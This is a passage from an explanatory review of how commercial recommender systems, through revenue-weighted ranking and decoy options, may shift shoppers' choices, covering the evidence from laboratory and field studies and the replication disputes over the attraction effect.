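# Whether commercial AI recommenders shape buyers' preferences through pricing and framing

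## What recommenders optimise and what a preference is

A recommender is software that selects and orders the items a person sees on a website or app. Shops, travel sites, classified-ad boards and streaming services all run recommenders, and they usually train or test them against a commercial metric such as clicks, purchases, revenue or profit. People's choices depend partly on what they see, in what order and next to what. A recommender can therefore raise its metric by finding what people already want or by altering what they choose. How often recommenders alter choices, and whether that amounts to shaping preferences, is much less clear than critics or sellers tend to suggest.

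*No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options* (Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 experiment on a flight aggregator, a site that gathers itineraries from airlines and travel agencies. The site highlighted two flights above its list of results, the Cheapest and the Fastest. The Cheapest averaged $543 and almost 24 hours, and the Fastest $951 and just under 14. Some users also saw a third highlighted flight, labelled Featured, which the experimenters took from further down the list because it was worse than one of the other two. If the Featured flight cost $990 and took 16 hours, for example, the Fastest would be both cheaper and shorter, so a traveller who cares about money and time would have no reason to choose the Featured one. But it wouldn't be plainly worse than the Cheapest, because it would be about eight hours shorter. Psychologists call such an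 option a decoy. In laboratory studies a decoy often draws people towards the option that beats it, but it did not do so on this site.

Suppose it does work on a traveller, who would book the $543 flight if the screen showed two flights but books the $951 one when it shows three. The screen could have helped her notice what she wanted, changed what she wanted, or only changed where she clicked.

### From catalogue to screen

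Companies split recommendation into stages because no model can compare millions of products while a page loads. *Clicks Versus Conversion* (Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger, 2025) describes a typical case at Digitec Galaxus, a Swiss online retailer with more than 25 million products. When a customer opens the page for a lamp, the system first retrieves products that shoppers tend to visit in the same session as that lamp, then removes any that are unavailable. A scoring model then predicts how likely the customer is to click each remaining product, add it to the basket or order it, depending on which of these the engineers trained it to predict. The customer sees up to 16 products in descending order of score, after small adjustments for marketing.

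Retrieval is a cruder step than ranking. In the system that *OneMall* (2026) describes for shopping on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, the retrieval model processes user and item information separately. Only the ranking model can combine the two, for instance by checking whether the user recently bought the same kind of item.

Many platforms then add a re-ranker, a model that scores the items of a slate jointly, the slate being the set of items that appear together. *E2E-GRec* (2025) places business aims such as monetisation at this stage, along with diversity and fairness. The re-ranker that Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Independent Predictions*, built for the Chinese shopping app Taobao shows how the business aim gets in. One program proposes several orderings of 20 items. Another gives each ordering a score:

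R(S) = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p₂₀w₂₀

Here pₖ is the predicted probability that the person scrolls as far as position k and clicks the item there, and wₖ is a weight that the company sets. The score is the expected number of clicks if every weight is 1, expected sales if each weight is the predicted value of a purchase, and expected advertising revenue if each weight is an advertiser's bid. The app displays the ordering with the highest score. In a 14-day live test, the new evaluator raised clicks by 0.70% and commercial revenue by 3.67% over the old one. The published figures do not show why revenue rose so much more than clicks.

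A recommender can also account for revenue in its last stage without joint scoring. *Fast and Feasible* (Shirokovskikh, Soboleva and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm tested at Avito, a Russian classified-ads platform. It starts from the existing search results and swaps neighbouring items to increase income from paid promotion, while keeping relevance, fraud risk and other quality measures within limits. Revenue rose by 2% in a test on about 56 million searches. The algorithm uses fixed estimates of each item's revenue and relevance, whatever its neighbours are, so it can move a profitable item up but cannot detect that one item sells better beside another.

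Finally, the platform logs what people did and trains the next model on the log. Digitec Galaxus used twelve weeks of logs. According to *DRanker* (2026), Disney+ retrains its homepage ranking frequently during the week on several months of viewing. If a decoy led the traveller to book the fast flight, the log records that booking, and a model that scores items one at a time will treat it as ordinary evidence that she prefers fast flights.

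### The metrics

Clicks are the easiest response to collect, but they are a poor proxy for sales. Weiss and colleagues gave separate groups of visitors versions of the same scoring model that differed only in training target. Over twelve days, the version trained on orders raised the value of sales more than five times as much as the version trained on clicks, while drawing slightly fewer clicks than a plain similarity ranking. The click-trained version did not significantly raise even clicks. These results come from one company with one page layout, but the choice of metric took only a few lines of code to change and has large effects on what people see.

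The measures a company uses to judge its recommender depend mostly on how it earns money. *Economic Recommender Systems* (De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach, 2023) reviews 135 papers and lists the usual measures as clicks, conversion rates, revenue, the mix of items sold and general engagement. A retailer that earns money from sales gains by shifting purchases towards items with higher margins. A site funded by advertising gains from clicks, and a subscription service gains from keeping people engaged.

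*A/B Testing Measurement Framework for Recommendation Models Based on Expected Revenue* (Hejazi nia, Hosseini and Sih, 2019), based on work at the office-supplies retailer Staples, splits revenue per visit into the conversion rate (the share of visits that end in a purchase) and the average order value. If 3 visits in 100 end in a purchase and the average order is $80, revenue per visit is $2.40. A recommender can raise that figure by getting more people to buy or by getting the same people to buy more expensive things. Replacing the average order value with the average margin per order gives profit per visit. *T-REX* (2026) reports that Amazon used a similar measure, judging a grocery recommender on gross contribution profit as well as sales.

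It also matters whether a recommender is judged on clicks per visit or clicks per visitor. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, call the first the click-through rate and the second lifetime value. If 100 people each visit once and 10 of them click, both measures are 10%. If a slower campaign gets the same 100 people to visit five times each and collects 25 clicks in all, the click-through rate falls to 5% while lifetime value rises to 25%. A system that learns from each visit separately is not rewarded for the effect of today's recommendation on later visits, whereas one that learns from the visitor's whole history is, and so has an incentive to influence later behaviour. Short-term and long-term results can differ in practice, if only slightly. In a month-long test reported in *Design and Evaluation of Whole-Page Experience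 Optimization for E-commerce Search* (2026), two versions of a search page raised clicks equally and revenue almost equally, but long-term revenue fell by 0.001% under one version and rose by 0.005% under the other.

Jannach and Adomavicius (2017), in *Price and Profit Awareness in Recommender Systems*, used a public set of film ratings to simulate how far a recommender can favour the seller before buyers leave. They gave each film a random profit averaging $2 and reordered every user's top ten by profit, admitting only films above a minimum predicted rating. When every user bought one film from the list, a minimum of about 4.5 raised average profit by half with very little loss of accuracy. They then let users leave if their lists were less relevant. Profit peaked at about the same minimum and fell when they admitted films with lower predicted ratings, though every profit-aware setting they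 plotted still earned more than ranking by relevance alone. The profits are invented and the buyers highly simplified, so the size of the gain means little, but the simulation does show that a seller can have a motive to steer buyers while limiting how far it steers them.

Travel companies describe some of what their rankings optimise. KAYAK's *How we work* explains that the default flight order balances price and convenience. When several sellers offer the same flight, the cheapest is highlighted and the rest are ranked mainly by click-through rate and what they pay per click. For hotels, KAYAK also considers its own expected revenue. Expedia's *How our sort order works* states that commission can raise a hotel above similar ones but does not raise airlines. Booking.com's *How we work* discloses that properties with a thumbs-up badge pay the company a higher commission. These statements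 are undated, come from interested parties, and omit the weight given to each factor.

Shoppers' behaviour is ambiguous evidence of whom a ranking serves. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* reports a large randomised experiment at an online retailer in which personalised rankings made people search and buy more than a bestseller list did. By contrast, *Learning to Comparison-Shop* (2025) reports that at Airbnb, a model that learns how guests compare listings raised the booking rate by 0.6%, while guests viewed 0.88% fewer listing pages before asking to book. Airbnb's engineers interpret the shorter search as efficiency, and they may be right, but a ranking that got guests to settle early would produce the same pattern.

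### Reading a preference off a choice

Economists usually infer a person's preferences from what she picks, a method called revealed preference. If our traveller takes the $951 flight instead of the $543 one, they infer that saving ten hours is worth at least $408 to her, or about $40 an hour. Recommenders depend on the same method, since they treat every click and order as evidence of taste.

The inference only works if she noticed both flights. In the online shopping logs that Zhang and colleagues used, people scrolled far enough to see only about 58% of the items on the page, and not choosing an item they never saw reveals nothing about their preferences. The inference also requires that her choice not depend on how the flights are presented. If adding a useless third flight can flip her decision, then she values an hour at more than $40 when that flight is there and at less than $40 when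 it isn't, so her booking no longer reveals a single value for her time. Rafai and colleagues write that preferences, "or at least their expression through choices", vary with the way a site sets out the options.

The logit, the most common statistical model of choice, has the assumption built in. It gives the probability that a person picks option i as

P(i) = exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

where vᵢ is the value of option i and the sum runs over all the options on offer. Let exp(v) be 3 for the Cheapest, 2 for the Fastest and 1 for the Featured flight. With two flights on the screen the shares are 3/5 and 2/5. With three they are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. The newcomer has taken a sixth of each rival's customers, and the ratio between the rivals is still 3 to 2. This constancy is the independence of irrelevant alternatives: adding an option leaves the ratio between the shares of the existing options unchanged.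 Regularity asks for less. It requires only that adding an option never raises the share of an existing one.

| Highlighted flights | Cheapest | Fastest | Featured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flights | 60% | 40% | – |
| Three, both assumptions hold | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Three, only regularity holds | 56% | 28% | 16% |
| Three, neither holds | 50% | 45% | 5% |

The 56–28–16 split breaks independence because the Featured flight resembles the Fastest and takes most of its customers from it, which changes the ratio between the two original flights from 3:2 to 2:1. Similar products often compete this way, and nobody would say the site had tampered with anyone's preferences.

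The 50–45–5 split is stranger, because the Fastest's share rose from 40% to 45% when a worse flight was added. If every traveller assigned a fixed value to each flight and chose the highest, anyone who picked the Fastest out of three would also have picked it over the Cheapest alone, so adding a flight could never raise the Fastest's share. This holds however much the values differ between travellers, which is why, as Rafai and colleagues note, the decoy effect contradicts every model of this kind. The one benign explanation is that travellers may have learned from the $990 flight that fast flights on this route are expensive and that $951 is a fair price, and changed their values accordingly.

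The Taobao re-ranker predicts each click from the whole sequence, so it does not have to satisfy either assumption. It could in principle represent an item that is more likely to be clicked when it appears next to a bad one.

### Three meanings of "shaping"

Someone who claims that recommenders shape preferences might have any of three things in mind, and they need different evidence.

The mildest effect is a **choice shift**, in which a frame changes one choice and the change disappears when the frame does. A frame is a feature of presentation that changes choices without changing the options, such as highlighting a flight already on the list. To establish a choice shift, an experimenter randomly assigns people to screens with and without the frame and compares what they pick. Rafai and colleagues did this, though the site could record only whether a user went on to a seller's website, which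 it counts as a conversion, and not whether she bought the ticket.

A change in **willingness to pay**, the highest price at which she would still buy, is different from a change in what she chooses. Suppose her limit for the fast flight is $1,000. The decoy may lead her to pick that flight at $951 without changing her limit, so she would still refuse it at $1,001. Or something on the page may raise her limit to $1,100 while she books the same flight at $951, and the sales data would not show the change. Researchers therefore can't measure willingness to pay by counting choices at one price. They have to vary the price at random or collect bids under rules that make it costly to misstate one's limit. Jannach and Adomavicius cite experimental work in which inaccurate recommendations distorted willingness to pay.

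The strongest claim is that the recommender causes a **lasting preference change**, meaning a change in what a buyer would choose later, in settings where the original frame is absent. Testing this requires a group that saw the frame, a comparable group that did not, and a later choice by both on a neutral screen, preferably on another site. A platform's ordinary logs can't provide this evidence, because the recommender is still selecting what she sees when she makes the later choice. If she books fast flights all year on a site that keeps putting them at the top, her taste may have changed, or she may be responding to the same ordering each time. Even a well-controlled result would need some interpretation, because trying a fast flight and liking it also changes what a buyer will choose next time. Behavioural welfare economics addresses the further question of which of her conflicting choices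 should count as her real preference.

Charging different people different prices is none of these. Jannach and Adomavicius describe systems that estimate each customer's willingness to pay and set a personal price from the estimate. If one traveller would pay up to $1,000 for the fast flight and another up to $1,200, a site that charges them $951 and $1,150 has changed the offer, but both may still want exactly what they wanted before. The practice may be unfair, but it works by measuring preferences, and it works best when they are stable. In principle, an experiment can easily separate personal pricing from changes in preferences. If the flight and its price are the same for everyone and only the presentation varies, personal pricing cannot explain any difference in what people choose. Outside experiments the two are harder to separate, because a price that a person sees today can affect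 what she regards as a normal price next month.

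## How a decoy changes a choice, and how reliable the effect is

The Fastest flight ($951, 14 hours) and the Cheapest ($543, 24 hours) present a trade-off between price and duration. The Featured flight counts as a decoy because it is similar to the Fastest but slightly worse. The Fastest is therefore the target, meaning the option the decoy is meant to make more attractive, and the Cheapest is the competitor, meaning the alternative to the target.

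Any flight that costs more than $951 and takes between 14 and 24 hours would be a decoy for the Fastest. A flight that costs $990 and takes 30 hours would not, because the Cheapest also beats it on both price and time. A decoy for the Cheapest would take longer than 24 hours and cost between $543 and $951. Researchers call such options asymmetrically dominated because the target matches or beats the decoy on every attribute and the competitor doesn't.

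The resulting rise in the target's share is called the decoy effect, or the attraction effect. Castillo notes that researchers have used "attraction effect" for two different results, only one of which violates regularity. The distinction matters because in several studies the target gains relative to the competitor while its own share stays flat or falls.

### The first experiments

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. Each option was described by only two numbers. In one beer question, the target cost $1.80 a six-pack and was rated 50 out of 100 for quality, while the competitor cost $2.60 and was rated 70. Huber and colleagues placed the decoy in one of four positions.

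| Type of decoy | Price | Quality | Average gain for the target, all products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | $1.80 | 40 | 13 points |
| Extreme range | $1.80 | 30 | 13 points |
| Range and frequency | $2.20 | 40 | 8 points |
| Frequency | $2.20 | 50 | 4 points |

Matched groups of students saw different decoys, and many of the students answered again two weeks later with the decoys removed. Between groups, the target's share rose in 18 of 24 cases, by 9.2 points on average, while only about 2% of choices went to the decoy. The gain ranged from 16 points for television sets to 2 for lotteries. When Huber and colleagues compared each student's two sets of answers, the effect was much smaller, with the target taking 53% of choices without a decoy and 56% with one. They suspected that students had simply repeated their earlier choices. Even a net shift of 9.2 points, though large for a seller,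 leaves most people's choices unchanged.

Koscielniak and Tyszka (2019), in *Nieistotne alternatywy wyboru mają znaczenie* (roughly, "irrelevant alternatives matter"), note that Tyszka studied the decoy effect in 1977. They credit its later revival to an example from the psychologist Dan Ariely.

Ariely's example is a subscription page from *The Economist* that offered web access for $59, the print edition for $125, and both for $125. The print-only offer is the decoy, since the combined offer gives more for the same money. In *Predictably Irrational* (2008), Ariely reports that 84% of his business students chose the combined subscription when they saw all three offers, and 32% did when he removed the print-only offer.

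These figures come from classroom answers, not the magazine's sales. A version of the test that Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan published in 2004 had only 59 students and found a smaller rise, from 43% to 72%. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) tested the same offers on 515 picnickers in Boston. Among those who had to pick a subscription, 26% took the combined offer without the decoy and 23% took it with the decoy. In a second attempt with 2,003 web users, the share fell from 25% to 21%, though 18% of those who saw the decoy picked it, so many were probably not reading closely. The example also doesn't isolate the decoy's effect, because readers learn from the print-only offer that the paper magazine costs $125 by itself, which is a reason to regard the web access as free.

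Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher, described the related compromise effect in 1989. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) defines it as the effect of adding an option that makes one of the original two look like a compromise between extremes. Suppose the shop in the beer question adds a superb beer at $3.40. The $2.60 beer is now the middle option instead of the expensive one, and some people who would have bought the $1.80 beer move up to it. None of the three beers is a bad deal, so an outsider who inspects the range can't tell whether the shop stocks the $3.40 beer for people who like it or to influence what other customers buy.

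### Why a useless option might matter

A decoy might change how much weight people give to each attribute. In the beer question, the competitor leads the target by 20 quality points, which is the whole quality range when only those two beers are on offer. Adding a beer rated 40 widens the range to 30 points, so the lead covers two-thirds of it. Adding one rated 30 instead widens the range to 40 points, so the lead covers only half. If people judge a difference relative to the range they see, the competitor's quality advantage seems smaller, while the target's 80-cent price advantage seems as large as before. A frequency decoy works on price instead. A beer at $2.20 falls between the two existing prices of $1.80 and $2.60, which may draw attention to price and make the 80-cent difference seem larger.

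The 1982 results fit this account badly. The extreme range decoy should have had a larger effect than the moderate one, but it didn't. The frequency decoy's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Rafai and colleagues add that shifting weights can't explain why the effect is stronger in younger people and in people who trust their intuitions more.

The decoy may instead give the buyer a reason to choose the target. She may be unable to say whether 20 points of quality are worth 80 cents, but she can easily say that the target is better than the decoy. *Seeking subjective dominance in multidimensional space* (Ariely and Wallsten, 1995) describes a decision maker who actively looks for such relations because they simplify the task. Simonson's 1989 experiments also support this explanation, since both the decoy effect and the compromise effect tended to be stronger among people who expected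 to justify their choices to others.

Counting how many rivals each option beats could also favour the target. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) models a person who ranks the options on each attribute and credits an option for its full rank, so second place is worth something. Suppose quality has a weight of 0.6 and price 0.4, and an option earns an attribute's weight for every rival it beats on that attribute. With two beers, the competitor wins by 0.6 to 0.4. With the decoy added at $2.20 and a rating of 40, the target comes first on price and second on quality, which earns 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.4. The competitor comes first on quality and last on price, which earns 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The target now wins, though the weights are the same. This rule doesn't produce the compromise effect, because a middle option beats one rival on each attribute and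 earns 1.0, and the extreme option that the heavier attribute favours always earns more.

*Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) explains the decoy effect through attention. A shopper who notices the decoy also thinks of the target that beats it, so the target can come to mind directly or through the decoy, while the competitor can only come to mind directly. The decoy should then work even when nobody can buy it, and the paper cites several experiments in which an unavailable decoy raised the target's share. If that holds on shopping sites, a sold-out product left on the page could act as a decoy.

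People may well do more than one of these things. Rafai and colleagues conclude from their review that no single explanation accounts for every factor known to strengthen or weaken the effect.

### A regret model, worked through

Caspar Chorus and colleagues introduced random regret models for travel choices in 2008. These models formalize the comparisons between options by assuming that a buyer tries to avoid regret. *Simulation in discrete choice models evaluation* (2024) explains that this regret comes mainly from rejected options that outperform the chosen one. Because the regret from choosing an option depends on what else is available, the models don't satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

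A stripped-down version needs only subtraction. Put time and price on scales where lower is better. The regret of option i is the sum of the amounts by which it is worse than each other option:

R(i) = Σⱼ Σₖ max(0, xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)

where xᵢₖ is the score of option i on attribute k. Each option has a choice weight of exp(−R), not buying has a fixed weight of exp(−1), and an option's share is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

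In one example, the target is slow and cheap, with a time of 0.8 and a price of 0.2, and the competitor is fast and expensive, with a time of 0.1 and a price of 0.8. The target costs less but is 0.7 slower, so its regret is 0.7. The competitor is faster but costs 0.6 more, so its regret is 0.6. The competitor leads by 38.8% to 35.1%.

Adding a decoy at 1.0 and 0.4 leaves the target's regret unchanged, because the target beats the decoy on both attributes. The competitor costs 0.4 more than the decoy, so the competitor's regret rises from 0.6 to 1.0. The decoy's regret is 1.3, because it is 0.2 slower and 0.2 more expensive than the target, and 0.9 slower than the competitor.

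| Option | (time, price) | Regret before | Share before | Regret after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.7 | 35.1% | 0.7 | 33.0% |
| Competitor | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.6 | 38.8% | 1.0 | 24.4% |
| Decoy | (1.0, 0.4) | – | – | 1.3 | 18.1% |
| Not buying | – | – | 26.0% | – | 24.4% |

With the decoy added, the target overtook the competitor. The ratio of target buyers to competitor buyers rose from 0.9 to 1.35, so independence fails. But the target's own share fell by two points because the decoy attracted 18% of people, so regularity holds.

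That changes if the decoy is made worse by raising its time to 2.0 while its price stays at 0.4. The competitor's regret stays at 1.0, because the competitor loses to the decoy only on price. The decoy's regret rises to 3.3 and its share drops to 2.9%. The target now gets 39.1%, more than it had with no decoy, so regularity fails too. However, the share of people who buy nothing also rises, from 26.0% to 29.0%. A seller who used this decoy would lose some sales altogether, and would gain overall only if the target earned enough more than the competitor to make up for them.

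The same arithmetic yields a compromise effect. Options at (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) each have a regret of 0.5 and sell equally well. Adding a third at (1, 0) raises the first option's regret to 1.5 but the middle one's only to 1.0, so the middle one sells about 1.65 times as well as the first. One fixed rule for comparing options can therefore generate both effects, which makes it useful for simulating buyers, but this is not evidence that shoppers feel regret.

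### The replication dispute

By 2014, marketing courses routinely taught the decoy effect. That August, the *Journal of Marketing Research* published two large sets of failed attempts to reproduce it, along with replies from the researchers who had made it famous.

Frederick and colleagues thought the effect might depend on describing the options only with numbers, as most experimenters had done. They ran 38 studies, 19 of them with products that people could taste, see or recognise by name, and sorted the results by how they had presented the options.

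| Presentation | Tests | Significant decoy effects |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5 | 4 |
| Numbers plus a picture or a verbal description | 5 | 2 |
| At least one attribute seen, tasted or otherwise conveyed without numbers | 27 | 0 |

Frederick and colleagues' most informative studies kept the options the same and changed only how they were presented. In one, 507 people chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516. The decoy was a 23% chance of winning $507, which is worse than the second gamble in both respects. When the chances appeared as percentages, the decoy raised the second gamble's share from 14% to 28%. When they appeared as shaded areas on a wheel, the share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it. In a study of televisions, adding a decoy raised the share choosing the television it was meant to favor from 33% to 57% when picture quality was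 shown as numerical ratings, but that share fell from 53% to 35% when it was shown in sample photographs. The fall didn't recur when they repeated the study with about 4,000 web users.

In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) tried to produce the effect 91 times, using 73 sets of options from 23 product classes, and succeeded 11 times. Chance alone would produce about five significant results at the usual 5% threshold, so 11 is weak support for a real effect. It is also significantly fewer than studies of that size should have found if the effect were general. Like Frederick's team, Yang and Lynn found that pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect much smaller.

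Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect depends on conditions that many of the failed studies did not meet. Shoppers must be close to indifferent between the target and the competitor, easily see that the target beats the decoy, and not find the decoy repellent. Simonson's reply focused on the second condition. Lee (2014), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes him as saying that the effect occurs "only if people perceive asymmetric dominance". Simonson argued that shoppers looking at television pictures judge each picture by itself and stop comparing. He offered a study of paper shredders, with 95 participants, in which a decoy raised the target's share from 21% to 36.2%. If about half saw each version, roughly 10 people chose the target without the decoy and 17 chose it with the decoy, a difference that chance could produce.

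The conditions explain some of the failures. Frederick's team used jalapeño popcorn as a decoy for butter popcorn of the same brand, but a person who likes chilli wouldn't agree that it is worse. They also offered grape and cherry drinks that split people almost evenly, but each person could still have had a firm favourite, which a decoy can't change. The results with the wheel gambles are harder to explain. Almost nobody chose the decoy, so people evidently saw that it was worse. In a follow-up, participants judged the chances shown on the wheels almost exactly right and the decoy still had no effect, so seeing that a decoy is worse may be necessary, but it wasn't enough here.

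Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an effect. In 1998 Sen, using short verbal descriptions, reported that a decoy had raised a restaurant's share from 38% to 61%. Frederick and colleagues point out that Sen had excluded the 18 people who chose the decoy. With them included, the target's share is about 37%, no higher than without the decoy. Frederick's team, by contrast, tested for violations of regularity with the most cautious assumptions they could make. One of their null results could still favor the seller. They showed photographs of hotel rooms, with an average room at $120 as the competitor, a very nice one at $180 as the target, and a less nice one at $180 as the decoy. The target slipped from 70% to 67%, so there was no decoy effect in the strict sense. But the decoy took 13%, so the $120 room fell from 30% to 20% and 80% of people chose a $180 room. This is also the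 pattern in the first regret example, though with 129 respondents it may be noise.

Both sides mostly agree on the conditions under which the effect appears. Huber, Payne and Puto are right that a failure to find it outside those conditions doesn't refute the original finding. But the conditions are strict enough that the laboratory result can't support the popular claim that adding a dominated option reliably helps sell the option that dominates it.

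### Reversed effects

Sometimes a decoy hurts the option it resembles, which Frederick and colleagues call a repulsion effect. When they added a diluted grape drink to a choice between normal grape and cherry, the share choosing normal grape fell from 53% to 39%, just short of statistical significance. The effect was significant only for bottled water, where the target's share fell from 70% to 52% after they added a decoy called Duck Fart Spring Water. That name makes it an extreme test, and it plainly breaks the rule against repellent decoys. The researchers suggest that a bad product can taint similar ones, much as mediocre French food might put a diner off excellent French food.

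Later work suggests that layout also matters. In experiments from 2018 and 2022, Spektor and colleagues found reversed decoy effects with visual stimuli that were not arranged in a line. This may not carry over directly to products on a page, but if it does, the same decoy could help the target when the three items are in a row and hurt it when they are in a grid.

### When the effect appears and when it fades

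*Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) observes that animals show the effect too, so numerals can't be essential. Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) describes three online experiments that presented the options as points in a scatterplot. Two found good evidence of the effect and the third was inconclusive. A scatterplot is a picture, but unlike a photograph of a hotel room, it shows each attribute as a position that people can compare at a glance. The effect may therefore depend on whether people can compare the options one attribute at a time, and numbers are just the most common way to let them. The wheel gambles don't fit this explanation neatly, since people can also compare shaded areas.

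Because the effect depends on buyers being nearly indifferent between the target and the competitor, it applies to fewer choices than it may seem to. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) criticised researchers for studying only people close to indifference, which reveals little about shoppers with a clear preference. They proposed measuring the effect in money, as the extra amount a person will pay to have the target instead of the competitor. If that amount is small, a decoy can change which of two similar flights a traveller picks, but it won't sway someone who would pay $300 to avoid a long layover.

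The decoy effect also weakens when people have time to reconsider. In *Fast Then Slow*, Crosetto and Gaudeul rewarded people for choosing quickly among options with an objectively measurable value, but let them revise their choices later. The effect first rose, then declined as people corrected their early choices. At least part of the effect is therefore a shortcut that people abandon when they think for longer, so a shopper who checks out at once is more exposed to it than one who leaves the item in her basket overnight.

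Devine et al. (2025) note that decoy experiments have almost always used two serious options and one decoy, whereas real shoppers face many options and possibly several decoys at once. Huber and colleagues suspected in 1982 that dominance would be harder to spot among more options, and they suggested testing this by adding decoys to some copies of a mail-order catalogue.

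## Decoys in real shops and recommendation lists

In 1999 John Doyle and colleagues reported putting decoys on the shelf of a British grocery store, much like the test Huber's team had proposed for catalogues. Few researchers ran similar tests, and by 2014 Frederick and colleagues knew of only five studies that had produced the decoy effect with options that weren't highly stylised. Several larger field studies have appeared since, with results ranging from no effect to a 14% rise in profit.

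### Beans, diamonds, wine and fan subscriptions

Doyle's team studied a store that sold two brands of baked beans, one better and one cheaper, and added a third product that was clearly worse than one of them. According to Rafai and colleagues, this was either a brand that cost more than the good beans but was no better, or cheap beans in damaged cans. *Testing the asymmetric dominance effect and its explanations* reports that a well-chosen decoy raised sales of the brand that customers had bought least often. Larsen's popular summary, *Decoys and Market Share*, puts the swings at 20% to 40%, but doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points or whether they all come from the store.

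One of Doyle's decoys wasn't for sale. The team offered a smaller can of the cheap beans at the price of the larger can, then took the small cans away and left the sign. Larsen writes that sales of the cheap beans still rose sharply. Rafai and colleagues cite a similar result from crowdfunding, where sold-out "early bird" offers changed which of the remaining offers people chose. Both findings support the idea that a sold-out product left on a page can act as a decoy. A 2019 report of three further field experiments, on hand hygiene in a food factory, was retracted because of anomalies and because nobody could trace the data collection.

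Diamonds suit this kind of research because buyers can compare them on a few graded attributes: cut, carat weight, colour and clarity. UBC Sauder's *Retailers use ‘decoy effect’ to lure consumers into buying pricier products* (2021) gives the example of a shop that offers a half-carat diamond for $3,000, a higher-quality one-carat diamond for $10,000 and a 1.05-carat diamond for $9,500. The one-carat stone is a decoy for the 1.05-carat stone, which is larger and cheaper. Such decoys can arise without planning because large online jewellers list thousands of stones whose prices keep changing, and some stones end up dominating others.

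In *Profiting from the Decoy Effect* (2020), Wu and Cosguner tracked sales of individual diamonds at a leading online jeweller. They couldn't observe what buyers noticed, so they used one statistical model to estimate both the probability that the market detects a given case of dominance and the effect of detection on the sale hazard, the rate at which unsold diamonds sell. They put the probability of detection at 11% to 25% and estimate that detection raises the sale hazard to between 1.8 and 3.2 times its normal level.

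UBC Sauder adds that buyers of cheaper stones are more likely to discover decoys but less likely to buy because of them, while the opposite holds for expensive stones. If the highest discovery rate goes with the smallest effect on buying, and the lowest rate with the largest effect, the average effect is much the same across the market. The hazard would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 1.8 = 1.20 times its normal level for cheap stones and 0.89 × 1 + 0.11 × 3.2 = 1.24 times for expensive ones, so dominating diamonds would sell about 20% to 24% faster. Wu and Cosguner estimate that the decoy effect raises the jeweller's gross profit by 14.3%.

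That figure depends heavily on the model. A diamond that dominates another is usually a good deal, so it would tend to sell faster even if nobody looked at the decoy, and the model has to separate this effect from the decoy's. It also matters what the extra buyers would otherwise have bought. Someone who takes the 1.05-carat stone instead of the one-carat stone has only avoided a mistake. The decoy has changed a choice in the sense of the beer experiments only if the buyer would otherwise have taken the half-carat stone.

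Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, looked for the decoy effect on crowded supermarket shelves. They analysed 3.6 million wine purchases by about 755,000 loyalty-card holders at a British chain between August and October 2019. The records covered purchases but not shelf stock, so the researchers assumed that every wine bought in a store on a given day was available to all its wine buyers that day. They used average ratings on Vivino, a wine app, to measure quality. They then compared how people chose within 20 pairs of popular wines, each with a cheaper wine and a better-rated one, when the other wines on the shelf differed. Dominated alternatives shifted preferences by roughly 1%, and the size of the shift depended on shoppers' purchase histories.

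This is a looser test than the laboratory ones, because Devine and colleagues counted a wine as dominating if it beat the average of the other wines. Suppose the target costs £8 and is rated 4.0, and the other wines are a £6 bottle rated 3.0 and a £12 bottle rated 4.2. Their averages are £9 and 3.6, so the target counts as dominating, although it doesn't beat either bottle on both price and quality. Wines were also not randomly assigned to stores, and stores that stock different wines may have different customers. With those reservations, 1% is the best available estimate for a shop with many options, and an effect of that size could still matter to a large chain.

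In *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024) encouraged randomly chosen artists on pixivFANBOX, a Japanese site where fans pay artists monthly subscriptions, to add a decoy plan. In their example, an artist offers one reward for 300 yen a month and another for 500 yen. The decoy costs 1,000 yen and comes with the same reward as the 500-yen plan. They report that adding a decoy plan significantly raised sales, which they take as evidence of the attraction effect.

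However, sales can rise without a decoy effect. People use the site to support artists, and a fan who pays 1,000 yen for the 500-yen reward doubles what the artist earns from her even if nobody else changes plan. In an earlier, non-randomised comparison on the same site, artists who added a decoy plan saw the logarithm of their sales rise by 0.634 relative to artists who didn't. The paper describes this as a 0.6% increase, but it corresponds to about 89%. At the example prices, moving every fan from the 300-yen plan to the 500-yen plan would raise income by only 67%, so something besides the choice between those two plans can affect sales. Some artists probably sold the expensive plan itself, or added it while their audiences were growing.

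### The flight experiment in detail

Rafai and colleagues ran the largest randomised test inside a commercial recommender. They assigned each web browser to a version of the flight site that highlighted either two flights or three, so returning visitors always saw the same version. They focused on 146,851 of the 200,992 searches, those whose results contained at least one possible decoy. These came from 44,255 users, counting each browser as one user. When several flights could serve as a decoy for the same target, the program chose the one that departed closest to the target's time, to keep their schedules similar. When the results contained decoys for both the Cheapest and the Fastest, it chose between the decoys at random.

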